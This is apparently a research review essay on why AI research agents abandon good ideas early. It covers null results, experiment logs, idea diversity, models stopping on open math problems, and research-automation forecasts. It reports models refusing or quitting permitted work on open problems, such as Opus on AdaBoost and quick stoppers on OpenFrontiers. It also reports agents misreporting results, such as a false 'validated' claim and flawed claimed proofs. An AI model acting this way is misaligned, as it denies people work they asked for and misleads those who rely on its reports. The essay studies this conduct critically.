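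The other question was about the personas that language models adopt. The agent gave up its planned main finding after an early null result. It had also planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results. It dropped the other two without any evidence against them, much like the students who stopped searching once they knew where to find a ruby.

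The agents started with their most ambitious hypotheses, so hasty tests eliminated those first and left the least interesting ones. Telling the agents to explore longer didn't solve the problem. The experimenters had set a 48-hour minimum, but a second AI could waive it if it judged the exploration sufficient. GPT-5.6 Sol, working on the detector question with different software, also ran experiments too small to support its conclusions.

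The study covers only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Its many authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity, judged badly, or became locked into an early belief. The study also doesn't show that any of the six rejected detectors would have worked. The agents clearly rejected ideas on weak evidence, but it is unknown how many of those ideas were good.

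*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that switched to cautious changes after its first bold idea failed. These changes gave it no reason to try anything bold again, and the paper concludes that it would have kept making cautious changes without outside prompting. The hot stove effect predicts this pattern, though the paper is a case study of one agent.

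Small errors can also lead an agent to discard much more than the faulty part. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, report four attempts to turn an idea into a paper. At first, their system tested one hypothesis per idea, and even a minor coding error would make it revise the whole idea. They switched to several hypotheses per idea so that one could fail without ending the project.

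In one attempt, the plan was to combine a tree search with a model of an uncertain environment. Training completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the tree search with a simpler standard method and tested that on one seed. Both the new method and the baseline got near-perfect scores because the task was too easy. Someone who saw only that the project had ended might conclude that the original idea doesn't work, although the agent had never properly tested it.

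Trehan and Chopra also found the opposite error. In another attempt, the agent reported "Hypothesis successfully validated!" because its method matched a baseline, but that baseline had scored less than 10% of the baseline's published result. Such claims were hard to catch because the system judged results from the coding agent's own reports rather than the raw output. Only four ideas reached this stage and the models were from 2025, so we can't tell from the study which error is more common.

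### What a useful log entry holds

Many systems record little more than whether an idea worked. According to the survey *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Dolphin labels each result as improvement, maintenance or decline. The survey also finds that even systems that feed experimental results into new ideas do not tie their reasoning to the component that changed. *EvoScientist* (2026) has a model read a proposal and a report of its experiments, then decide whether to record the proposal as a "failed direction". The model may therefore label a whole direction as failed on evidence from one faulty version of it.

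Keeping a record of failures is still worthwhile. *Auto-RecSys* (2026), a system that improves recommendation software, stores a verdict and lessons from every experiment. Later sessions use them to avoid repeating ideas, which matters because a single training job can take hundreds of GPU-hours. The system also prunes whole categories of ideas that have consistently failed, which is reasonable only if the failures are independent. Suppose three ideas each bring a gain of one standard deviation and the agent tests each on one seed. If it uses a fresh baseline run each time, all three will look worse than the baseline only 1.4% of the time. If it compares them all with the same baseline run, the figure rises to about 7%, because a baseline that scores high by chance affects all three comparisons.

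The entry should therefore include the cause of the failure, as far as the agent knows it. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a flat learning curve can come from a weak idea, an unsuitable evaluation or a coding error. Its system, SAGE, generates several explanations and ranks them, whereas other agents settle on a single guess. *AgentX* (2026), which also works on recommendation systems, separates three outcomes: implementation failures, results that were not statistically significant, and changes that damaged some other measure. Only the last is direct evidence that the change does harm.

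In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026), a separate curator writes the entry. It sees the files from the failed attempt but not the agent's account of it, and must choose from fixed categories for the kind of failure and how far it extends. Before its next attempt, the research agent has to adopt or reject each record and justify its choice. This rule is useful because it lets the agent decide that an old failure doesn't apply. The fixed categories make records easier to search, but they could also force the curator to name a cause when the evidence fits several, which an "unknown" category would avoid.

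The conditions of the test matter as much as the cause. They include the rest of the recipe, the learning rate, the number of seeds and the size of the difference. An entry should also show whether an experiment was run. AlphaResearch, another system in the survey, rejects some ideas based on a simulated review score before running them, and a later agent shouldn't mistake such a rejection for a failed test.

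Finally, the entry should specify when to try again. Trehan and Chopra had their coding agent log its work, its decisions with reasons, and the files it changed, but told it to leave out next steps. Their template preserved earlier entries, which protects the conditions from later summaries. But an agent that follows it has nowhere to write that a rejected optimizer deserves another test at a lower learning rate. A better entry for SOAP in the first wave of the May speedrun might have looked like this:

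| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result | No improvement over the current recipe |
| Conditions | SOAP's own settings tuned, learning rate not retuned |
| Possible causes | Unsuitable learning rate, coding error, or no benefit from SOAP |
| Scope | This recipe only |
| Retry when | Someone has tuned the learning rate, or the recipe can use SOAP on part of the network |

Longer entries use up more of the limited amount an agent can read at each step. The agent in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* kept hitting its usage limits until the researchers cut what it had to reread and gave it a short summary of the project. A summary like this could keep the scope and the retry condition and link to the full entry for the rest.

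### Similar ideas as a rival explanation

Agents may explore little because they propose similar ideas to begin with, in which case better records of failure would not help much. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, tested this on 219,655 ideas from five language models and five ways of prompting them, across 12 scientific fields. They represented each idea's meaning as a list of numbers and measured the average distance between ideas in the same research area. It was 0.554 for AI ideas, 7.5% less than the 0.599 for human papers. The AI ideas were also closer to the papers the agents started from, at an average distance of 0.322, compared with 0.410 for later human papers citing that work.

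Failed experiments can't explain this, because the agents only wrote proposals. False beliefs about the literature don't seem to be the main cause either. A single prompt without any search or revision had a breadth of 0.546, within the range of 0.541 to 0.570 for the more elaborate systems. If those systems' reviewing steps were discarding unusual ideas, the simple prompt should have had greater breadth. This doesn't rule out false beliefs, because a model could still avoid an idea without mentioning it.

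The comparison probably exaggerates how much closer agents stay to the starting papers than people do. Each agent received five related papers, while a later human paper counted if it cited just one of them, so it could be about something quite different. Four of the five models were also small. But GPT-5.4, the strongest, had the narrowest range of ideas, so greater capability did not obviously fix the problem.

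Both explanations fit the August speedrun, but they fit different results. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, which looks like a shortage of ideas. But if Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 found similar ideas, that shortage can't explain why Fable 5 did so much better.

*What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) tested whether a narrow range of ideas makes agents perform worse. The researchers ran DeepSeek R1 on 22 machine learning competitions, with ten seeds and two search methods. The normal prompts encouraged varied ideas, while the altered prompts asked for similar ones. Under the altered prompts, the share of attempts that earned a medal fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with the other.

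About half of this drop came from two competitions on converting written text into its spoken form. Agents told to propose similar ideas kept trying the same model, T5, and failing to make it work. The agents with varied ideas sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had something else to try. Variety therefore helped partly because it gave agents alternatives when their own code failed. The agents with similar ideas needed to fix T5 or drop it sooner, so a rule against abandoning ideas would have made their results worse. This benefit of variety should shrink as models get better at coding, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues expect the choice of ideas to matter more for other reasons.

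Later evidence on whether varied solutions help agents is mixed. *FML-bench* (2025) found that among agents using the same language model, those with more varied solutions tended to do better. In a much larger version of the benchmark, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six agents on 18 tasks in 324 runs, all with GPT-5.4, and found almost no correlation (0.012) between the variety of solutions and the final improvement. But they pooled tasks with very different room for improvement. On one task every agent averaged at least 0.79 on their scale, and on another none exceeded 0.02. Differences this large could hide a modest benefit of variety within each task.

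Zou and colleagues also provide some evidence that discarding ideas too quickly can hurt results. One of their agents undoes every change that doesn't immediately improve the result. It ranked first on tasks where improvements were common, but sixth where they were rare. They then built an agent that starts the same way, but branches out from several of its best earlier candidates when progress stalls. Its average improvement was 0.208, compared with 0.192 for the first agent. The gain is small and the results varied a lot between runs, but it came from a different search method with the same language model and number of steps.

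Some agents neglect a good approach without any false belief about it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent running on Qwen3.7-Max that read a paper and acknowledged that its method worked. The agent then ran a different experiment that didn't answer the question, and never went back to the method. A more accurate log would not have helped, because the agent had already identified an approach that worked.

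## Reports from mathematics: models that stop because a problem is known to be open

The agents in the previous section misjudged their own experiments. A language model that gives up on a famous open problem usually has its facts right, because able people have tried and failed to solve it. Its mistake is to infer that it can't solve the problem either. The fact that a problem is open is weak evidence for that, because few people may have tried it, or they may have used methods that couldn't have found the answer.

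Mathematical cases are useful because a correct proof shows that the model could solve a problem it had declined. But people mostly publish successes. Willison (2026) made this point about ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The company reported spending less than $2,000 on each, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without finding a solution.

### The AdaBoost counterexample

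The AdaBoost algorithm combines many weak classifiers, each only slightly better than guessing, into a strong one. It gives every training example a weight. In each round, it picks the classifier that does best under the current weights, then shifts weight toward the examples that classifier got wrong. In 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) shows that they don't always do so.

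Wang first posed the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Deep Think in a single prompt, which labelled it an "unsolved problem target". Opus regularly refused to work on it because it recognised the problem as open, and the other models did the same at some point. Gemini often claimed solutions with obvious flaws. When Wang told GPT-5.4 Pro to "keep pushing", it tried again but made no real progress.

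After about ten failed attempts, Wang divided the work. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted solutions, while Opus read the attempts in fresh conversations, summarised them and proposed directions. GPT-5.4 Pro found, as a partial result, that two AdaBoost systems can run side by side and compete for updates. Opus then outlined two options, building a counterexample from such a pair or proving that no such pair could work, and rated the proof unlikely to succeed. GPT-5.4 Pro still tried the proof several times. When Wang explicitly told it to look for a counterexample, it found one after a few more failures.

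In the counterexample, the system further from a shared repeating pattern wins the next five updates. These shrink its distance from the pattern to about 31% of its previous value for the first system and about 45% for the second. The two distances stay in balance only if the first system wins about 40.26% of these bursts in the long run. Wang proves that this share is irrational, so the weights never settle into a repeating cycle, where the share would be a ratio of whole numbers.

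The models' refusals were a mistake, since GPT-5.4 Pro supplied the key argument and Opus, which had refused most often, suggested where to look. But even when they worked on the problem, the models spent much of their effort trying to prove a false statement, and urging them to persist didn't change that. This is a single project without a controlled comparison, so it doesn't show how much the refusals delayed the work.

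People make a similar mistake about which answer to look for. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which proposed a limit on how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, experts had largely agreed with Erdős and tried harder to prove the conjecture than to disprove it. A problem can therefore remain unsolved after many attempts while one of its two possible answers is nearly untried.

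### The prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture

A graph is a set of points joined by lines, called edges. A cycle double cover is a collection of closed loops that together use every edge exactly twice. For example, the outlines of the regions on a map form one, counting the outside as a region, because every stretch of border has a region on each side. The cycle double cover conjecture, from the 1970s, is that every graph without a bridge has such a cover. A bridge is an edge whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two.

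In July 2026, OpenAI released a proof by its model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. It also published the full prompt, in OpenAI's *Prompt Used for "A Proof of the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture"*. The prompt has several instructions against stopping:

- Assume that a complete proof exists.
- Don't search the web to find out whether the conjecture is open, and "do not answer that it is open".
- Don't return a partial result or an explanation of why the problem is difficult.
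- Work for at least eight hours "before even thinking of returning or giving up".

The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that the run took just under an hour with 64 agents working in parallel, so the model didn't need the eight hours.

Much of the prompt concerns how to organise those agents. OpenAI told the model to start with very different approaches and not to tell most agents which one it currently favored, so that they wouldn't all make the same mistake. The model also had to keep a register of approaches, mark the stuck ones, and reopen one only if an agent proposed a new mechanism. That last rule is much like the retry condition in a good experiment log. OpenAI gave all these instructions at once, so we can't tell from the proof whether the ones about persistence made the difference.

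Instructing the model to assume that a proof exists is also risky. OpenAI could not have known that the conjecture was true before the model proved it. If it had been false, 64 agents would have kept looking for a proof that doesn't exist, much as GPT-5.4 Pro did with AdaBoost. It would be safer to tell the agents to assume that the problem can be solved, without telling them whether the conjecture is true.

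In *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, Howlett (2026) quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who described most of the prompt as "scaffolding aimed at getting the LLM to actually put in the effort". In Sutherland's view, the problem lasted so long because experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, which can keep it unsolved. He expects language models to find more easy solutions to supposedly hard problems.

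The proof fits this explanation, since it is short and mostly combines methods that people had already tried. If Sutherland is right, a problem's age overstates how much work has gone into it, because many of those years passed after people had stopped trying. But the cycle double cover conjecture received a lot of attention, so neglect can only be part of the explanation.

### Agents that had to continue

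Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) provide the best measurements of early stopping in *OpenFrontiers*. They tested seven agents on 50 research problems, 40 recently solved and ten still open. Each agent had three hours per problem and had to submit its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The problem files didn't say whether a problem was open, but the agents could have recognised famous ones such as the Jacobian conjecture. Most of the solutions also appeared after June 2026, the training cutoff that Yao and colleagues used for the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

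In one set of runs, the session ended when the agent stopped. In the other, a program resumed the session whenever the agent stopped with at least a minute left and no valid proof. The table shows how many of the 40 solved problems each agent proved.

| Agent | Median minutes before stopping, offline | Offline: may stop | Offline: resumed | Live web: may stop | Live web: resumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
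| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 3.1 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 27 |
| GPT-6-luna | 1.7 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 30.3 | 2 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 90.0 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 22.2 | 3 | 3 | 13 | 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 180.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The first three agents typically stopped within a few minutes, with medians from 0.3 to 4.1 minutes across all the test conditions, out of 180 allowed. Offline, they solved 2 problems between them when they could stop and 13 when the program resumed them. Each agent had only one attempt per problem, so the increase for any one agent could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain an increase this large across all three. The agents that already worked for longer gained almost nothing, and GLM-5.3 fell from 2 solved problems to 0.

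Besides giving the agent more time, each message that resumed an attempt included the time remaining and the status of the submission, and suggested concrete work to do with the available tools. These suggestions may have helped as much as the refusal to let the agent stop. They didn't always work. Sonnet 5.5 kept repeating that no progress was possible. The program ended an attempt after 20 consecutive rounds without tool use, which happened in 41 of Sonnet's 50 offline attempts. Its median attempt still lasted only 5.1 minutes.

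Persistence also took a lot of time. GPT-6.1-sol's resumed offline attempts produced five additional proofs, but 40 of them ran until the time limit, using 120 hours. When it could stop, it found its first two proofs in about two and a half hours, judging by its typical attempt. An operator with thousands of problems and little computing time might therefore prefer agents that give up quickly, but stopping after three minutes is a poor choice for someone who needs a particular problem solved.

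The gains were also mostly on easier problems. Three problems accounted for 44 of the 53 proofs from runs that were offline or had older literature. People had solved all three with short constructions, and Yao and colleagues rated them less important than the rest.

Early stopping did even more damage when the agents had web access. Sonnet 5.5 found 6 proofs when it could stop and 24 when the program resumed it. Nearly all the successes with web access came from attempts that had opened a published solution, so Sonnet had been stopping early on problems whose answers it could have looked up.

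### Conjectures drawn at random

Famous problems are unrepresentative of open problems in general. In *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs*, Jenne, Brown and colleagues (2026) instead drew 200 conjectures at random from recent mathematics preprints, one per paper, and gave them to OpenAI's models in up to three passes.

| Pass | Model | Conjectures attempted | Proposed proofs | Proposed counterexamples |
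|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-5.6 Sol | 200 | 33 | 49 |
| Second | GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 118 | 11 | 15 |
| Third | GPT-6 Astra Pro | 92 | 11 | 6 |

The models proposed an answer to 125 of the 200 conjectures. A new instance of the same model reviewed the answers and accepted 84% of them. The number of correct answers could be considerably lower, since the reviewer may share the solver's errors and no experts checked the results.

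In the first pass, the models could search the web, and the prompt described "unresolved" as an acceptable outcome. Jenne and colleagues noticed that some responses read more like literature reviews than attempts to solve the problem. The median response used 18 web searches. For the later passes, they removed web search and told the models not to "infer that it is unsolvable because it is labeled open". The models then resolved 26 of the 118 remaining conjectures, followed by 17 of the remaining 92.

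These later successes can't all be due to the new instruction. The second and third passes also used stronger models, shorter extracts from the papers, and the earlier attempts. In the third pass, 7 of the 11 proofs built on those attempts. The models might have resolved many of the same conjectures even if the prompt had not mentioned the open label.

Models that are forbidden to give up might invent proofs instead, but there was no clear sign of this. The reviewing model accepted every answer from the third pass, compared with 80–85% from the first two. However, a stronger model also reviewed the third pass, and it could be better at writing false proofs that it finds convincing.

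The counterexamples show that a conjecture can be open without being hard. The reviewing model rated about 60% of those from the first two passes as standard objects that a specialist would try early on. Some only exploited a badly worded conjecture, such as one "refuted" by the trivial group, which has a single element. Jenne and colleagues point out that authors also publish conjectures that nobody has yet attempted. If a model stops because it assumes experts have tried and failed to settle such a conjecture, its assumption is false, and would not justify stopping even if it were true. An attempt also cost little, with a median of between $0.41 and $1.71 per pass, so a model would need a strong reason not to try.

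### Three reasons to stop

A model may stop because it believes that earlier attempts make success unlikely, because it doubts its own ability, or because training taught it to finish quickly. In all three cases it may remark that the problem is open, but the causes should affect different tasks and respond to different remedies.

| Cause | Where the model should stop early | What should make it continue |
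|---|---|---|
| Belief about earlier attempts | Problems it recognises as open | Learning that someone has solved the problem |
| Low estimate of its own ability | Any task that looks too hard for it | Learning that a similar model has succeeded |
| Trained economy of effort | Any long task, even an easy one | Training that rewards longer work, or a program that resumes it |

The refusals in Wang's project are the best evidence for the first cause because the models gave the problem's open status as their reason, though that may not be why they refused.

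*AI models need moral support to make discoveries* (Goedecke, 2026) argues for the second cause. One of its examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs. With ten disks it takes 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 moves, and DeepSeek-R1 called writing them all out "impossible". The solution is well known, so the model can't have stopped because others had failed. Goedecke concedes that it is hard to tell whether a model in this position underestimates itself or is accounting for a limit on the length of its answers.

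He also describes Anthropic's cryptography work of July 2026, in which Claude Mythos kept trying to give up the search for a new attack on the cipher AES. Its operators checked in every few hours and told it to keep looking for something important. Although the model was capable, it needed repeated encouragement, but the case doesn't separate the effect of low confidence from the effect of knowing that experts had studied AES for decades. Anthropic's attack on the signature scheme HAWK, from the same month, was a separate result.

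A model's low estimate of its own ability can also be partly justified. When Goedecke removed a small Qwen model's tendency to refuse, it attempted the puzzle with eight disks and failed about halfway through.

A trained tendency to save effort is harder to observe, and none of these studies examined how the models' training affected it. Goedecke recalls early coding agents that were asked to review every file in a project but stopped after a few. The task was not difficult and nobody had failed at it before, though he attributes the behavior to models imitating people.

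The OpenFrontiers results also suggest that recognising a problem as open doesn't fully explain why a model stops. Sonnet 5.5 and the four open-weight models all ran in Claude Code on the same problems. Sonnet's median offline attempt lasted 18 seconds, while the other models' medians ranged from 22 minutes to the full three hours. All five models probably recognised the famous problems as open, so they must have differed in what they inferred from that, in their confidence, or in how much effort they had been trained to spend.

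No experiment appears to have varied only the stated status of a problem. Yao and colleagues removed the status from every problem file and varied whether the agent could stop. Jenne and colleagues changed their instruction about the open label at the same time as the model, the context and web access. Wang and OpenAI had no comparison group.

Such an experiment would be easy to run. The full OpenFrontiers benchmark contains 76 problems whose solutions appeared after June 2026. Researchers could take a model trained before then and tell one group of its copies that the problem was open in June, tell another that someone has since solved it, and tell a third nothing. Both statements would be true. Researchers should record how long each copy works as well as what it solves, because solutions are so rare that an effect on them would be hard to detect. If the copies told of a solution work much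 longer, their beliefs about earlier attempts matter. If all three groups stop after 18 seconds, correcting those beliefs won't help.

### Listed as open, already solved

A problem's "open" label can also be out of date or wrong. The best-known example involves the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved several of them, but the model had only found solutions already in the literature, according to the news site Slashdot. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted it.

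GPT-5 was still useful because it found papers missing from the website's record. The error was to take "listed as open" to mean "unsolved" and then claim the solutions as new.

Other lists have the same weakness. Yao and colleagues collected 12,151 problem records and warn that an "open" label only reflects what the source claimed on a certain date. They labelled another 46% as unassessed, mostly because the sources gave no current status. When they reviewed an early version of their benchmark, they found a supposedly new solution whose answer was already in the literature. They also found that four problems in their open set had been solved in 2026, including whether ζ(5) is irrational.

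Jenne and colleagues had two models filter out conjectures that weren't really open. The second model rejected 337 of the 2,261 that the first had let through, because they were already settled or were only background. Even so, nine of the proofs in the final sample concerned conjectures that a later preprint had already settled. In three of the nine, the model also gave an independent argument.

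Measures that stop models from giving up can make this error more likely. OpenAI told its model not to search for a solution to the cycle double cover conjecture, and Jenne and colleagues removed web search. A model that doesn't search can't find out that someone has already solved the problem. It may also fail to credit the work it builds on, and Bloom criticised the cycle double cover proof for its lack of citations.

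An agent can avoid most of this conflict by attempting the problem first and searching the literature before it claims anything new. It will sometimes waste an attempt on a solved problem, which matters little if the attempt costs a dollar. For a long and expensive attempt, a separate agent could search first and pass on any solution it finds, but not mention that the problem is still open if it finds none.

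### Will the barrier disappear?

Goedecke expects this kind of stopping to disappear by itself. As AI discoveries enter the training data, models will learn that systems like them can solve open problems. Until then, they will find reports of such discoveries when they search the web.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced 372 results on open problems from an unreleased model. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports the company's statement that a single agent produced almost all of them from a single prompt. This suggests that a model can work on hundreds of open problems without repeated prompts to continue, at least when OpenAI runs it.

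There is similar evidence for a public model. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* reports that, according to Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, Claude Fable reproduced about half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access.

However, a single prompt can put a lot of pressure on a model. The cycle double cover prompt was also a single prompt, and it told the model in several ways that it must not give up. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the 372 results. The other prompts may have included similar instructions.

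The release also doesn't show that Goedecke is right about the cause. Most of the famous AI discoveries date from May 2026 or later, so they probably had little influence on the training of a model that was already producing results by September. If that model is more persistent, OpenAI more likely trained or prompted it to be. Yao and colleagues tested seven models in the same autumn, and the three from OpenAI and Anthropic still tended to stop within minutes.

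Their data test Goedecke's prediction only weakly. The three models released in August and September worked longer than the OpenAI and Anthropic models with a June cutoff, as he would expect. But so did Kimi-K3, which came out in June, and the models come from different companies. A better test would compare successive models from one company, using the same prompt on problems whose solutions were not in their training data.

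More discoveries will also bring more recorded failures. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and claims to have fully solved 63% of the 372 in the release. That is about 234 problems, or 6% of those the model tried. At this rate, an attempt is worthwhile if a full solution is worth more than about 17 attempts, so a problem's being open is a poor reason not to try it once. For an agent of similar ability, this model's failure on a problem would be a much better reason to skip it than mathematicians' failures decades ago. OpenAI has published the successes, but other agents can't yet tell which of the remaining problems its model tried, or for how long.

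## Calculations for forecasts of research automation

If agents do most AI research and drop good ideas because of false beliefs about prior art, research will speed up less than the number of agents suggests. How much less depends on how many more ideas the agents have than they can test, and on whether the forecast already accounts for this mistake.

### How forecasts turn automated researchers into progress

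The most detailed current model is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI takes over all of a leading company's coding. In the second, AI improves in research taste (skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from them) until it matches the company's best researcher. In the third, AI improves itself without needing human researchers.

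The quality of ideas enters the model through a simple product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput.

Experiment throughput depends on coding labor and on compute, the processing power available for experiments. Research taste is the value the company gets from each experiment, with the median human researcher set at 1. If S is the efficiency of the company's AI software, then

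growth rate of S = research effort / S^β,

where β describes how much harder improvements become to find as the easy ones run out.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project began dating the first stage mainly by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimates that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation of coding corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. His colleague Eli Lifland now thinks that a top researcher's research taste is worth 4 times the median researcher's, up from 3.7, and that AI's taste improves faster than he had assumed.

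The research group Forethought has published a model, by Davidson and Houlden, of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software faster and faster without additional compute. According to AI Futures Project, the model relies mainly on how quickly the compute AI systems need for the same performance has fallen. AI Futures Project instead thinks research taste would drive most of such an explosion.

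Both approaches resemble Charles Jones's 1995 growth model, in which new ideas arrive at the rate δL^λA^φ. L is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing ideas, and δ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent φ describes how existing ideas help or hinder the search for new ones. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The AI Futures Model uses a λ of about 0.5 for coding labor, so doubling the number of coders increases their contribution by only about 41%.

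### Where the models already count abandoned ideas

None of these models has a separate parameter for ideas that researchers wrongly abandon. But other parameters already include part of the resulting loss, so a forecaster who deducts that part again will count it twice.

In forecasts of research automation, the effect of false beliefs about prior art fits most naturally under research taste. An agent that drops its best ideas learns less from each experiment, so by definition it has worse taste. A test in which the agent chooses from a given list of experiments can't detect the ideas that the agent would never have put on the list.

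Historical trends already reflect false beliefs about prior art, because the human researchers who produced them also dropped good ideas for this reason. If people and agents both lose 20% of useful ideas this way, a forecast based on those trends needs no correction. If the rates differ, the forecast needs correcting only for the difference.

Estimates of coding uplift also reflect the failings of current agents. But people still choose much of what those agents work on, so the estimates are weak evidence about an agent that picks its own experiments.

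The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, where two people run the same experiment, rather than for false "tried" beliefs, which leave an experiment unrun. The two still interact, because a larger group loses fewer ideas if its members drop different ones, which partly offsets the duplication. If they all drop the same ideas, adding researchers doesn't recover them, and the loss acts like a lower δ. A λ estimated from human teams, whose members hold different beliefs, could therefore be too high for a thousand copies of one model.

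### The delay from losing a fixed share of ideas

The numbers in the following calculations are illustrative, because nobody has measured what share of useful ideas agents lose.

Suppose effective research effort doubles every T months, and agents lose a fraction f of the useful ideas, so that only 1 − f of their effort counts. They catch up with the level they would otherwise have reached once their effort has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − f). This takes

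T × log₂(1/(1 − f)) months.

| Share of useful ideas lost | T = 3 months | T = 6 months | T = 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 50% | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Losing half of all useful ideas delays progress by only one doubling time of research effort, which is a matter of months if effort is growing quickly.

The relevant comparison is usually with human researchers. If they lose 20% of useful ideas and agents lose 50%, the delay for T = 6 months is 6 × log₂(0.8/0.5), or about four months, instead of the six months given by a baseline with no lost ideas.

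The delay also builds up gradually. If agents begin losing half of the useful ideas today, after a long period without losses, the progress that would have taken the next six months takes 9.5 months, a delay of 3.5 months. The delay reaches the full six months only after several more doublings.

A doubling time of six months may be too short. Kokotajlo's figure of five months applies to uplift minus 1. Starting from an uplift of 2, uplift itself takes about eight months to double, and faster coding speeds up research less than proportionally because experiments still need compute. *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses a much simpler model with eight parameters, and was published by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In most of the model's simulations, research output rises 300-fold to 3,000-fold by 2035. If that is relative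 to early 2026, output doubles every 9 to 13 months on average, and losing half of the useful ideas would delay research by about that long.

Data from inside the companies could narrow this range, but little of it is public. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Even the evaluators saw several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence.

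The formula also assumes that effort keeps doubling on schedule whatever the agents achieve. In a software intelligence explosion, growth in effort comes from the agents' own progress, so losing useful ideas slows that growth too. If compute is fixed and agents always lose the same fraction f of useful ideas, every step takes 1/(1 − f) times as long. Progress that would have taken 12 months takes 15 if they lose 20%, and 24 if they lose half. In that case, the delay is proportional to the time the progress would otherwise have taken and can exceed one doubling time.

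Losing a constant share of useful ideas would not decide whether such an explosion happens. In the AI Futures Model, progress can accelerate through taste alone if taste doubles more than β times for each doubling of effective compute, a measure that combines compute with software efficiency. Always losing half of the useful ideas lowers taste at every point but doesn't change how fast it doubles. A loss that grows with capability would be more serious. Suppose taste would otherwise rise eightfold, but the share of useful ideas that agents keep falls from 80% to 40% over the same period. Taste then rises only fourfold, so it doubles twice instead of three times.

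### When agents have more ideas than they can test

A novelty check's false alarm rate does not measure f. AI Scientist v1's check rejected about half of the new ideas in Liu and colleagues' audit, but the agent might never have tested most of the rejected ideas even if they had passed.

Suppose a team of agents has 1,000 ideas, of which 100 work, and enough compute for 50 tests. If it picks ideas at random, it will find five that work on average. Suppose a novelty check first discards 500 ideas at random. About 50 of the remaining 500 work, so 50 tests again find five on average. The check discards about half of the working ideas, but the team loses only the effort of running it. With N ideas and compute for B tests, random discards reduce the number of tests only if they remove more than 1 − B/N of the ideas, which is 95% here.

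A team that can tell good ideas from bad ones loses some of the ideas it would have picked, because the check discards them. The size of this loss depends on how well the agents choose.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models choose between research proposals in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with experience in the field scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher confidently scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores favored the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 chose it 60% of the time, but only at maximum reasoning effort, and scored 48% at low effort. With so few pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and every other model's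 score was within the range of chance.

Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with the proposals' merits. Reversing the order of a pair could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although they were instructed not to.

The next table uses these percentages as the chance that agents rank a working idea above one that doesn't work. It assumes that the agents' scores for both kinds of idea follow bell curves of equal width.

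| Chance of ranking a working idea higher | Working ideas found in 50 tests, choosing from all 1,000 | Choosing from 500 after random discards |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 5 | 5 |
| 60% (Fable 5 on TASTE) | 9 | 8 |
| 77% (experts on TASTE) | 21 | 17 |

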